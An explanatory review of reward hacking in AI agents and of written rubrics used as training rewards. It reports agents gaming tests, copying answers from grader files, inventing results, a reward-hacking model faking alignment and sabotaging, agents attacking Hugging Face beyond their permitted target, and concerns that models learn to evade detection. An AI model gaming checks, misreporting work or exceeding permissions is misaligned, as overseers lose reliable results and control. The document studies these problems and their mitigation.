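The behaviour depended heavily on the prompt's wording and on whether the agent could ask for help. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, and one strict prompt cut the rate for OpenAI's o3 from over 85% to 33%. Wording mattered less on SWE-bench, where GPT-5's rate was 66% with a looser prompt and 54% with a stricter one. When Zhong and colleagues let the agent end the task and ask for human help, the rate fell from 54% to 9%. The same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's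 rate much less.

GPT-5's weights were the same throughout, so it was able to recognise an impossible task and stop, but it often kept trying to pass unless the prompt or the available actions made stopping easy. An instruction to pass the tests doesn't fully explain this, because GPT-5 and o3 both still had rates above 85% when the prompt asked only for a function matching the specification and said not to modify the tests. The set-up may have contributed by sending failed work back for up to ten submissions. Across all the models, allowing several submissions raised the average rate on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%.

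### Shortcuts when an honest solution exists

Few real tasks are impossible, so *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often agents take shortcuts on tasks they could complete honestly. The tasks have several steps, such as cleaning data, training a small predictive model and evaluating it. A grader outside the agent's reach recomputes the results. A separate set of rules searches the record of the run for exploits, such as copying answers from the grader's files or inventing results for a skipped step, and a run that contains one counts as an exploit even if its results are correct.

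DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6% (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%), compared with 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%) for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two models share an architecture and pretraining, but V3's later training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The intervals fit roughly 2 exploits by V3 and 38 by R1-Zero, each in about 275 scored steps and chains of steps. These overall rates are more dependable than the rates Thaman reports for each of four families of task, because V3's lowest family rate, 0.4%, would require over 200 observations in one family, far more than the paper describes.

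These results do not establish that reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero to take shortcuts. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the models differ in all of their training after pretraining, not just in their reward. The pretrained model may already have taken shortcuts, and V3's fine-tuning may have suppressed a habit that R1-Zero kept. Testing the pretrained model would help show whether the habit came before reinforcement learning, but the benchmark didn't include it. DeepSeek-AI rewarded R1-Zero for correct final answers and the right format, so a habit learned from that reward would have had to carry over to work with files and tools.

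Models from other companies follow a similar pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an exploit rate of 0.9%, while o3, which had much more reinforcement learning for reasoning, had a rate of 11.8%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were also trained with reinforcement learning, used no exploits on the standard tasks. Either their rewards did not teach the habit or other training suppressed it.

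The suppression may be incomplete. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts available. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on these versions, up from 12. The exploit rate rose to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 19.6% for o3 and 22.3% for R1-Zero. Claude's rise is too small to be significant by itself, but no model's rate fell. In chained tasks, exploits became much more common at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent could not check for itself.

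Thaman closed the loopholes by restricting access to the grader's files, checking each step and using stricter rules for the output. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). Developers can protect training tasks in the same way, since training can't reinforce an exploit that never earns reward. The agents may still have been disposed to use exploits, because the changes only gave them fewer chances to do so.

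Exploits also make it hard to measure skill. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depends on how METR scores those attempts:

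| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust. An attempt that took a shortcut doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's skill, and counting it as a success gives credit for the exploit. Leaving it out removes the data for several long tasks that would have been the most informative. METR also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

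### Wider effects of learning to exploit graders

Rewarding an exploit might teach a policy one trick, or it might strengthen something more general, such as a readiness to ignore stated limits. Anthropic studied this in November 2025 using a model that learned reward hacking during reinforcement learning in production coding environments. According to Thaman, the effects could spread well beyond coding. In some evaluations the model was broadly misaligned, pretended to share its developers' aims, or acted in ways that resembled sabotage. Certain countermeasures reduced these effects.

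Two other studies from 2025 that Thaman cites also found that narrow training can have broad effects. In one, fine-tuning on many harmless exploits led a model to exploit new tasks and sometimes to behave harmfully in unrelated ways. In the other, fine-tuning a model to write insecure code without disclosing it led to misbehaviour on unrelated prompts. Both studies trained models to imitate bad examples chosen by researchers, so they show that such habits can spread, but not that ordinary graders cause them. Anthropic's study is more direct evidence about graders because its model learned through rewards. It shows what can happen once a model has learned to exploit its graders, but not how often that happens in a developer's normal training.

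Agents have also shown interest in graders outside controlled studies. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation that had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

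### Which studies change the grader

A study can show that grading caused a habit only if it changes the grader and little else. The studies differ greatly in how closely they meet this condition.

| Study | What differs between the conditions | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | The reward, and practice at stating confidence | Pretrained model and questions |
| Shi and colleagues | A tenth of the training problems and their correct response | Starting models and training method |
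| Thaman, DeepSeek models | All training after pretraining | Architecture, pretraining and test tasks |
| Zhong and colleagues | Prompts, access to tests, and the option to stop | Finished models |
| METR | The scoring of cheating attempts | One finished model and its attempts |

The evidence is strongest for guessing, because changing the reward changed the behaviour in several experiments. But those experiments used small models that answered single questions, and an agent can also deal with uncertainty differently, for example by looking something up or asking the user. It is unclear how far the results apply to large agents.

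The experiments that Gupta and Joshi reviewed establish that a policy can learn to exploit a particular flaw in its grader. For example, a false reward for the word "python" ruined a model's arithmetic. The experiments don't establish that training makes an agent look for flaws in graders it has never encountered. Zhong and colleagues observed something like this broader tendency, as did Thaman, but both studied finished models whose training they did not control.

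Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model on the same coding tasks, with the loopholes open for some copies and closed for others, and then counting exploits on unfamiliar tasks. Developers could also search their own training records. The Decoder reported that after the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations of such cases and asked, among other things, whether the misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs.

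### Signs of improvement

In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports a large improvement between two of its models. Its test, based on the Hugging Face incident, measures whether an agent with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards of the released product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The error rate on an internal test of invented claims also fell, from 12.2% to 4.2%. If these results hold more widely, heavy use of reinforcement learning does not have to leave an agent with these habits.

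The figures come from OpenAI's own tests, in an announcement that promotes the model, and OpenAI does not explain which training changes produced them. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's. When METR evaluated Sol, it had warned that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour could mean that models had learned to avoid detection. METR said a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

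## How written rubrics supply a reward

A written rubric lists separate criteria for a judge model to mark, and a formula combines the verdicts into a single number used as the training reward. Besides correctness, the criteria can reward behavior that simpler graders overlook. For example, a grader that only runs tests gives an agent no credit for reporting a faulty test, and one that only matches answers gives none for admitting doubt.

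### From criteria to a score

Suppose an agent receives a customer survey and some cost data, and has to write a memo advising a company whether to build an offline mode for its app. No test suite can determine whether the advice is right, but an experienced product manager can write down what a good memo should contain and how much each part matters. The table applies four such criteria to two memos. The last criterion describes a fault, so its weight is negative.

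| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a clear recommendation that the survey supports | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Estimates the cost of the work | 3 | No | Yes |
| Considers at least one alternative | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Cites a figure that does not appear in the files | −4 | No | Yes |

Gunjal and colleagues turn the judge's verdicts into a reward with a normalised sum:

> reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

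The division keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a task with 20 criteria doesn't count for more than a task with seven.

Gunjal and colleagues phrase faults positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so a response earns the weight by avoiding the fault. Memo A then gets 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 points out of 14, or 0.79, and memo B gets 10 out of 14, or 0.71. Developers can instead subtract the weight when a response commits the fault, and divide by the sum of the positive weights alone. Memo A then scores 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70, and memo B scores (10 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.60.

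Memo A scores higher either way, because inventing a figure loses 4 points and leaving out the cost estimate loses only 3. If inventing a figure had a weight of −2, memo B would score higher, so whoever sets the weights decides which memo the policy learns to write.

### From scores to advantages

GRPO compares the scores within a group. Suppose the policy also writes memo C, which meets all three positive criteria and avoids the fault, and memo D, which contains only a sound cost estimate.

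| Memo | Score if avoiding the fault earns credit | Score if the fault costs points | Advantage with either score | Advantage if only a perfect memo passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.79 | 0.70 | +0.20 | −0.58 |
| B | 0.71 | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.58 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.40 | +1.73 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.30 | −1.40 | −0.58 |

The two ways of scoring faults produce the same advantages. Subtracting the fault makes every gap between the memos' scores 1.4 times as wide, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels this out. A developer that leaves out the division, as Xiaomi does, would get larger updates from subtraction.

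The choice also matters if the reward can't go below zero. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) subtracts faults and then raises any negative total to zero. Under that rule, an empty memo and a memo containing only an invented figure both score 0, so the reward doesn't favor the empty one. Giving credit for avoided faults separates them, but the empty memo then scores 0.29.

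With a pass-or-fail reward, memos A, B and D would all get the same advantage, although A is much better than D. If all G attempts in a group get the same verdict, the policy learns nothing from that group. When each attempt has probability p of passing, the chance of this is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a task that the policy passes 10% of the time, that is 43% in groups of eight.

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard measured how often graded scores avoid such ties. They trained a small model to rewrite search queries. With a pass-or-fail reward, scores varied within only 6.5% of groups, compared with 44% when the reward combined a rubric and a graded measure of the search results. The graded reward also improved, by up to 6%, a measure of how often the top three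 results contained an answer.

More than half the groups still had no variation in score, although the paper argues that a graded reward would almost always give the attempts different scores. The experiment used questions with known answers, and part of the reward depended on finding those answers, so it is better evidence for graded scores than for rubrics in work that has no checker. Variation is useful only if it reflects quality, since a judge that scored at random would also produce plenty of variation.

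### Checkers as rubrics with one criterion

If a rubric has a single criterion with a weight of 1, the formula gives 1 to a response that meets it and 0 to any other. If the criterion is passing all the hidden tests, a program can check it, and the score is the usual reward for a code repair. Gunjal and colleagues therefore describe RLVR as a special case of rubric rewards.

A rubric can also combine both kinds of grader. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. Where a criterion has a definite target, such as a time or a position in the picture, a language model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the target. The language model is not given the target, because it might copy it instead of extracting the value from the response. A judge model grades the other criteria.

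The Huawei researchers also give zero to any response that fails a criterion marked as essential, so that minor successes can't make up for a serious failure. FrontierCode treats a patch that fails a blocker in much the same way. If the recommendation were essential in the memo task, memo D would score zero.

Yu and colleagues compared this reward with a plain checker on three sets of training questions. Average scores over 15 benchmarks were 77.7 with the rubric and 76.4 with the checker on the first set, 78.1 and 76.4 on the second, and 78.2 and 77.4 on the third. They reported the version of each model that did best on these same benchmarks, which somewhat inflates all the scores. The gains are small but consistent, and they show that a rubric can reward something a checker leaves out, even on tasks that already had checkable answers.

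### Rubrics compared with overall scores

A developer could skip the rubric and have a judge model rate each response from 1 to 10. This takes no preparation, but the judge must infer what matters in each task, and nobody can see which quality lowered a score.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, tested this difference with the same judge. They took 130,000 requests people had made to chatbots and had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write a checklist for each. The model first saw several responses of varying quality, then listed the ways a response could fail and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. As the judge, it scored a response on each item 25 times and averaged the scores. For items that code can check, such as whether a word appears, the model also wrote a program, and the researchers averaged the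 program's result with the judge's score.

For each request, they sampled two responses from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. Instead of using GRPO, they then trained the model to prefer the response with the higher weighted average. In the table, FollowBench and InFoBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions. The FollowBench score is the share of requests on which the model satisfies every constraint, and the AlpacaEval score is adjusted for length.

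| Source of the preferences | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork, a reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Overall score from the judge | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklist with the same judge | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Training on the judge's overall scores made the model slightly worse on all four benchmarks, while training with the checklist improved its results on all four. One example suggests why. When asked to grade Spanish translations of "Hello how are you doing?", the judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a reply that mixed garbled fragments of several languages. With the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the garbled reply 0.

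The checklist's advantage over the reward model is less general. Skywork produced better results on AlpacaEval and slightly better ones on Arena-Hard, so checklists seem most useful when a request contains many specific requirements. Checklists also worked less well on a pretrained model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, which scored 51.7 on FollowBench after checklist training and 55.8 after simple imitation of example replies.

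Gunjal and colleagues found a similar advantage with GRPO. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Compared with an overall rating from the same judge, the best rubric reward produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of health advice, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini also graded HealthBench, so the gain there may partly reflect what that judge tends to score highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because its questions have known answers.

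Their experiments also compared two ways of using a rubric. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion and a program computes the weighted sum, as in the memo example. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation did best overall, perhaps because the judge can allow for cases that fixed weights handle badly. But a developer can't see how the judge weighed the criteria against each other, and so can't trace a low score to a particular failing.

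Exact weights seemed to matter little on average. In a separate test on HealthBench, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the criteria for faults left it at 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the criteria for faults made no difference because a model wrote them, and anticipating a policy's typical mistakes takes experience.

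Rubrics also make smaller judges more useful. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, switching from overall ratings to rubrics raised the trained policy's HealthBench score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the score rose from 25.3% to 27.9%. For agents that use tools, *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) similarly reports that small judges with rubrics gave a better training signal than more capable judges without them.

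### Rubrics in pairwise comparisons

A judge can compare two responses and pick the better one instead of scoring each separately. This may be easier for creative writing, where readers can often say which of two stories they prefer even when they can't score either one. But comparing every pair in a group of 16 responses takes 120 comparisons instead of 16 scores, and a preference alone doesn't show how much better the winner was.

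The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) says that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, an openly available model, using checkers wherever it could, and had the model judge its own responses to open-ended requests. The model ranked these responses by comparing them in pairs against three kinds of rubric. Core rubrics described the general qualities of a good assistant, prescriptive rubrics aimed to prevent reward hacking, and Moonshot's staff wrote others for particular kinds of instruction. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) lists clarity and relevance among the core criteria.

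Moonshot first taught the model to judge by training it on examples of human preferences. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot keeps updating the judge with attempts at tasks where correctness can be checked, in the hope that better judgment of mathematics and code will also improve its judgment of essays. This also depends on transfer, and the evidence on transfer from mathematics to conversation gives reason for caution. Moonshot credits the method with improvements in creative writing and other open-ended work, but it trained K2 with several kinds of reward at once, so the finished model's results can't show how much the rubrics contributed.

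### Who writes the criteria

HealthBench gives an idea of how much work and money expert rubrics require. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) says that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or almost ten per conversation and about 185 per physician. If each criterion took ten minutes to write and check, the work would take about 8,100 hours, or four years for one full-time employee. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a training task at $200 to $2,000, so 5,000 tasks would cost between $1 million and $10 million.

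As with an answer key, using a rubric costs much less than writing one. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run on instructions with an average of 7.4 expert criteria each. The judge graded about 12,800 responses for roughly $12, or about a tenth of a cent each. The average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then declined.

Experts spend much of their time making sure the judge applies the criteria correctly. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, describe how writers at Surge AI, a company that sells expert data, test each criterion. The writer grades a sample response by hand and checks that the judge gives the same verdict, then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. In one case, the criterion was that a poem avoid alliteration, and the judge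 flagged the phrase "his heart". The writer had to specify that alliteration meant the repetition of stressed consonant sounds.

Rubric writers also have to work out what the user wants. In another of the paper's examples, someone asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising a Spanish article on economics. A criterion based only on the literal request might reward a list of beginner's vocabulary, which would train the policy to ignore context.

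A language model can write the criteria much more cheaply, with or without a reference answer. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' medical examples, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the calculated full dose is 780 units, but the recommended starting dose is about 150. The model turned this answer into seven criteria, including the correct formula, the lower starting dose and the reason for caution. A judge can check these points without knowing any medicine.

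To compare the sources, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model alone | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

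A rubric written by a model alone raised the score about 8 points above the result for an overall rating. Spelling out the criteria apparently helps even when the model that writes them is no more capable than the judge. In a similar experiment, rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter model led to a score of 31.9%.

Giving the judge a reference answer helped about as much as a rubric written by a model alone (31.7% and 32.0%), and combining the two worked best. The physicians' rubrics did slightly worse than the best model-written ones, even though the test uses physicians' criteria. A developer with good reference answers may therefore not need experts to write rubrics, though someone with medical knowledge still has to supply or approve the answers. The paper gives no margin of error for these scores, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance.

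Bansal and colleagues limited the expert time they needed by using one rubric for every query. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their verdicts, and the researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as keeping the names and dates in the original question. A shared rubric suits an agent that does one narrow job repeatedly. For varied requests, Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of general criteria worked worse than rubrics written for each question, because it missed what each question required.

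### Results for agents in professional work

A judge that grades office documents needs them in a form it can read. *Agent-R$^2$* (2026) trains a small agent to produce such documents, and uses software to convert reports and slides into images for the judge. For spreadsheets, the software also supplies the recalculated values and formulas, so the judge can check both the appearance and the arithmetic. The researchers would have preferred a judge that could open and explore the files, but found this too inefficient for training.

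Mehta, Ritchie and Chen ran one of the larger experiments. They also work for Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in showing that expert rubrics work. They trained Kimi-K2.7, a later model from Moonshot, on 1,465 questions about professional documents with a median length of 27 pages. Experts wrote the questions from their own recent work, with about 11 criteria for each.

Training had three rounds. In the first, called distillation, the model learned to imitate a copy of itself that had seen written feedback on an earlier attempt. The other two used GRPO-style updates with groups of eight responses, and GPT-5.4 Mini judged every criterion. The researchers tested the model on GDP.pdf, a set of 100 new document questions, and on the 220 tasks in GDPval, where it had to use tools and produce finished work.

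| Measure | Before training | After distillation | After one rubric round | After two rubric rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP.pdf: tasks with every criterion met | 11.0% | 13.0% | 24.5% | Not reported |
| GDPval: average rubric score | 0.571 | 0.742 | 0.703 | 0.746 |
| GDPval: tasks with at least 90% of the points | 43 | 55 | 72 | 53 |
| GDPval: tasks with no points | 54 | 10 | 29 | 10 |

Most of the improvement on document questions came from the rubric reward. The model met every criterion more than twice as often without writing longer responses. This considerably narrowed its gap with GPT-5.6 Sol, the leading model at the time, which scored 30.7% on the public leaderboard.

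On GDPval, distillation alone produced nearly all the gain in the average score. The first rubric round produced more very good results but also more complete failures, and the second reversed both changes. The rise from 0.571 to 0.746 therefore overstates the evidence that rubric rewards improve agents' finished work. GPT-5.4 Mini also graded these tasks, and the model may have learned to suit that judge.

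*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* reports some supporting results from other tests. Surge AI trained agents with rubric rewards in CoreCraft, a simulated company, and their scores rose on three agent benchmarks they had not trained on. The gains were 4.5 points on a test of calling software functions; 7.4 on τ²-Bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench; and 6.8 on Toolathlon, a set of long and varied tasks. In a separate experiment, training a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 complex written requests raised the share of criteria it met on new requests by 15.5 percentage points.

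Rubrics could also reward qualities of code that tests miss, such as readability and staying within scope. FrontierCode scores patches this way, but it was designed to measure agents rather than train them. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) gives instructions for using a model to write criteria for coding agents. A negative criterion must describe something visibly harmful, such as a misleading edit, and can't just be the reverse of a positive one. Otherwise, a rubric could give 3 points for testing a change and subtract 3 for not testing it, so the same behaviour would count for 6. Such rules help make the score sensible, but they don't show that training on it produces patches that maintainers would accept. There is much less evidence that rubric rewards work for code than for document questions.

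### What someone must still decide in advance

A rubric lets developers train agents on work that has no single right answer. The likelihood rewards described earlier favour one reference memo, but under the rubric for the offline mode, a memo can recommend building or not building, as long as the survey supports it. A rubric also rewards several qualities at once. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, each new criterion adds a missing attribute to the proxy.

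A quality that no criterion covers still has a weight of zero. The memo rubric doesn't mention length, so a clear page and a rambling ten pages can get the same score, just as neat and tangled patches can pass the same tests. Rubric writers can find some omissions by studying weak responses, as Viswanathan and colleagues did, but training may produce new failures. In those researchers' early experiments, models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly. Some developers also revise their rubrics as training proceeds.

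The criteria also have to describe something the judge can see in the finished work. The judge cannot see whether the offline mode was worth building, because that will become clear only after customers have used it or a competitor has built one. The rubric rewards the agent for writing a memo that the product manager would approve of, and if the product manager's idea of a good memo is wrong, the agent will learn the same mistake.

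## How judge models and rubrics are exploited

A rubric reward can fail because the judge credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or because the rubric omits something that matters. In the memo about an offline mode, a judge that accepts "this will be expensive" as a cost estimate gives false credit. A policy that learns to pad the memo to ten pages exploits an omission, since no criterion covers length. A better judge would correct the false credit but not the padding.

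*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures these failures separately. The researchers used GRPO to train copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on medical and science questions. The reward was a normalised weighted sum of rubric scores, and the rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models. In each subject, one copy was trained with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the responses, but its grades did not affect training.

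Before training, the researchers compared each judge with the panel's majority verdict on responses to 1,000 questions per subject.

| Judge and subject | Agrees with the panel | Credits what the panel rejects | Rejects what the panel credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
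| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The paper calls the last two columns false-positive and false-negative rates, but each row adds up to about 100%, so they are shares of all verdicts. The chance that a judge credits an unmet criterion is higher than the false-positive column shows. For instance, if the panel rejected 70% of the science criteria, GPT-4o-mini credited 28% of the rejected criteria (19.8 ÷ 70).

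### How false credit grows during training

A rising reward can come from better responses, from false credit, or from both. To estimate the share of false credit, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the training judge had only just begun to credit. Their exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that the whole panel rejects:

> exploitation rate = Σ(w × N × J) ÷ Σ(w × N)

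Here w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not 25 training steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise. The sums cover every criterion for 300 test questions.

Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria of the memo, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three panel members reject the cost estimate (weight 3), and two of them reject the discussion of alternatives (weight 2). A split verdict does not count as exploitation, so the rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%.

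With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medicine with the weak judge, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rate does not separate deliberate-looking exploitation from noise. If an unreliable judge credits a criterion at one checkpoint, rejects it at the next and credits it again at the third, the criterion counts as new twice. Once real improvement slows, such reversals would make up more of the new credit even if the policy had learned no new way to exploit the judge. The rewards are therefore important additional evidence. When the policy was trained on medicine with the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to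 0.38 by step 250 and had slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept climbing.

Scores on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, followed a similar course. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 before training to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, still above its starting score. (The paper says it lost 25% of its gain, but these scores give about 20%.) The policy trained with the strong judge peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

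The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain why the judge had gone wrong in each of 53,447 cases of false credit, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three groups. The memo can illustrate all of them:

- Partly met criteria (36.0%): the criterion asks for a cost estimate and the assumptions behind it, and the judge accepts an estimate alone.
- Implied content (34.6%): the memo mentions a competitor's app, and the judge credits a comparison that the memo never makes.
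- Imprecise matching (29.4%): the criterion asks for the cost of maintenance, and the judge accepts a general remark about costs.

The weak judge gave false credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the different types of false credit occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones could remove much of the most common type without a better judge.

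### When the rubric and overall quality disagree

The panel also compared responses from the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the original model's, both with and without the rubric. Leaving out ties, the panel preferred the trained model on 373 of 432 questions (86%) when it used the rubric, and the original model on 355 of them (82%) when it did not. The paper's text gives these figures as 85.8% and 78.4%. On 304 questions, the same three graders favoured the trained model when they used the rubric and the original when they did not.

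Without the rubric, the graders also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average response had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. This probably explains part of the fall in factual correctness as well as concision, because the rating scale counted errors, and five or more false claims earned the lowest score. A response with three times as many claims and the same error rate would get a lower rating. In a separate analysis, responses that met more of the criteria for included content had about the same share of false claims but more of them in total, so a patient reading the longer answer would still encounter more false statements.

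The graders without a rubric were not entirely neutral either, because their instructions were to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate response. Other instructions might have narrowed the original model's lead. But judge models usually favour long answers, so a built-in bias is a less likely explanation for these graders' preference for short ones.

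### Why rubrics reward inclusion over judgment

Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from 500 of the rubrics. Inclusion criteria, which reward a response for containing something such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which require a response to avoid things such as errors or invented details, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a policy can add those to almost any medical answer without knowing more medicine.

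*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a RubricHub rubric that could reward padding. The question asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One sentence would answer it, but the rubric has 16 criteria. Three of them require a response to use two names for the condition at least twice each, include a section headed "Upper Age Limit", and list at least three anatomical factors in a numbered list. Another asks for a brief, direct statement of the age range. If the criteria had equal weights, a response that met those three requirements but was no longer brief would gain three points and lose one. More padding would not lower the score further, because the response can fail the yes-or-no brevity criterion only once.

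This is verifiability bias inside a rubric. A rubric author can easily list facts that a good answer might contain, and a judge model can look for each one. Confirming that an answer contains no errors is harder because every claim has to be checked. Assessing whether the answer has the right proportions requires working out what this reader needs and what a better writer would have left out. The reward uses a judge model instead of a test suite, but most of its weight still goes to the qualities that are easiest to specify and check.

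The evidence for this explanation is correlational, as the paper acknowledges. A direct test would train a policy on the same questions with more weight on errors and padding, but the study didn't include one. The HealthBench comparison is also weaker support than it appears to be. On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24. The paper connects the smaller effects with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, where absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. But those rubrics weren't used in training, and graders without a rubric never saw them. Length is a more plausible explanation, since responses to these questions grew 1.7-fold, compared with 2.8-fold on the others.

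Meanwhile, the trained model's HealthBench score had risen by almost half. A rubric-based benchmark can therefore show clear progress when graders without a rubric see a slight decline. This makes the HealthBench gains that Gunjal and colleagues reported less conclusive.

### Known biases and the shortcuts that policies find first

Earlier research found that judge models tend to favour long or flattering answers, answers that vouch for their own correctness, and particular wording or formatting. A normal training run mixes these biases with real improvement. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added one known bias at a time:

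> reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if a second judge found a chosen feature in the response, and 0 otherwise. The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained on instruction following or on HealthBench. The result is independent evidence that policies exploit biased judges, but it does not replicate the Scale AI experiment, because the researchers added the bias themselves.

The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight feature-task combinations. The table shows the training step at which exploitation began, with the odds ratio for the first 60 steps in brackets. A ratio above 1 means that successful responses were more likely than unsuccessful ones to contain the feature.

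| Rewarded feature | Instruction following | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 (1.09) | 91 (0.91) |
| Blessing phrases | Not exploited | 68 (1.02) |
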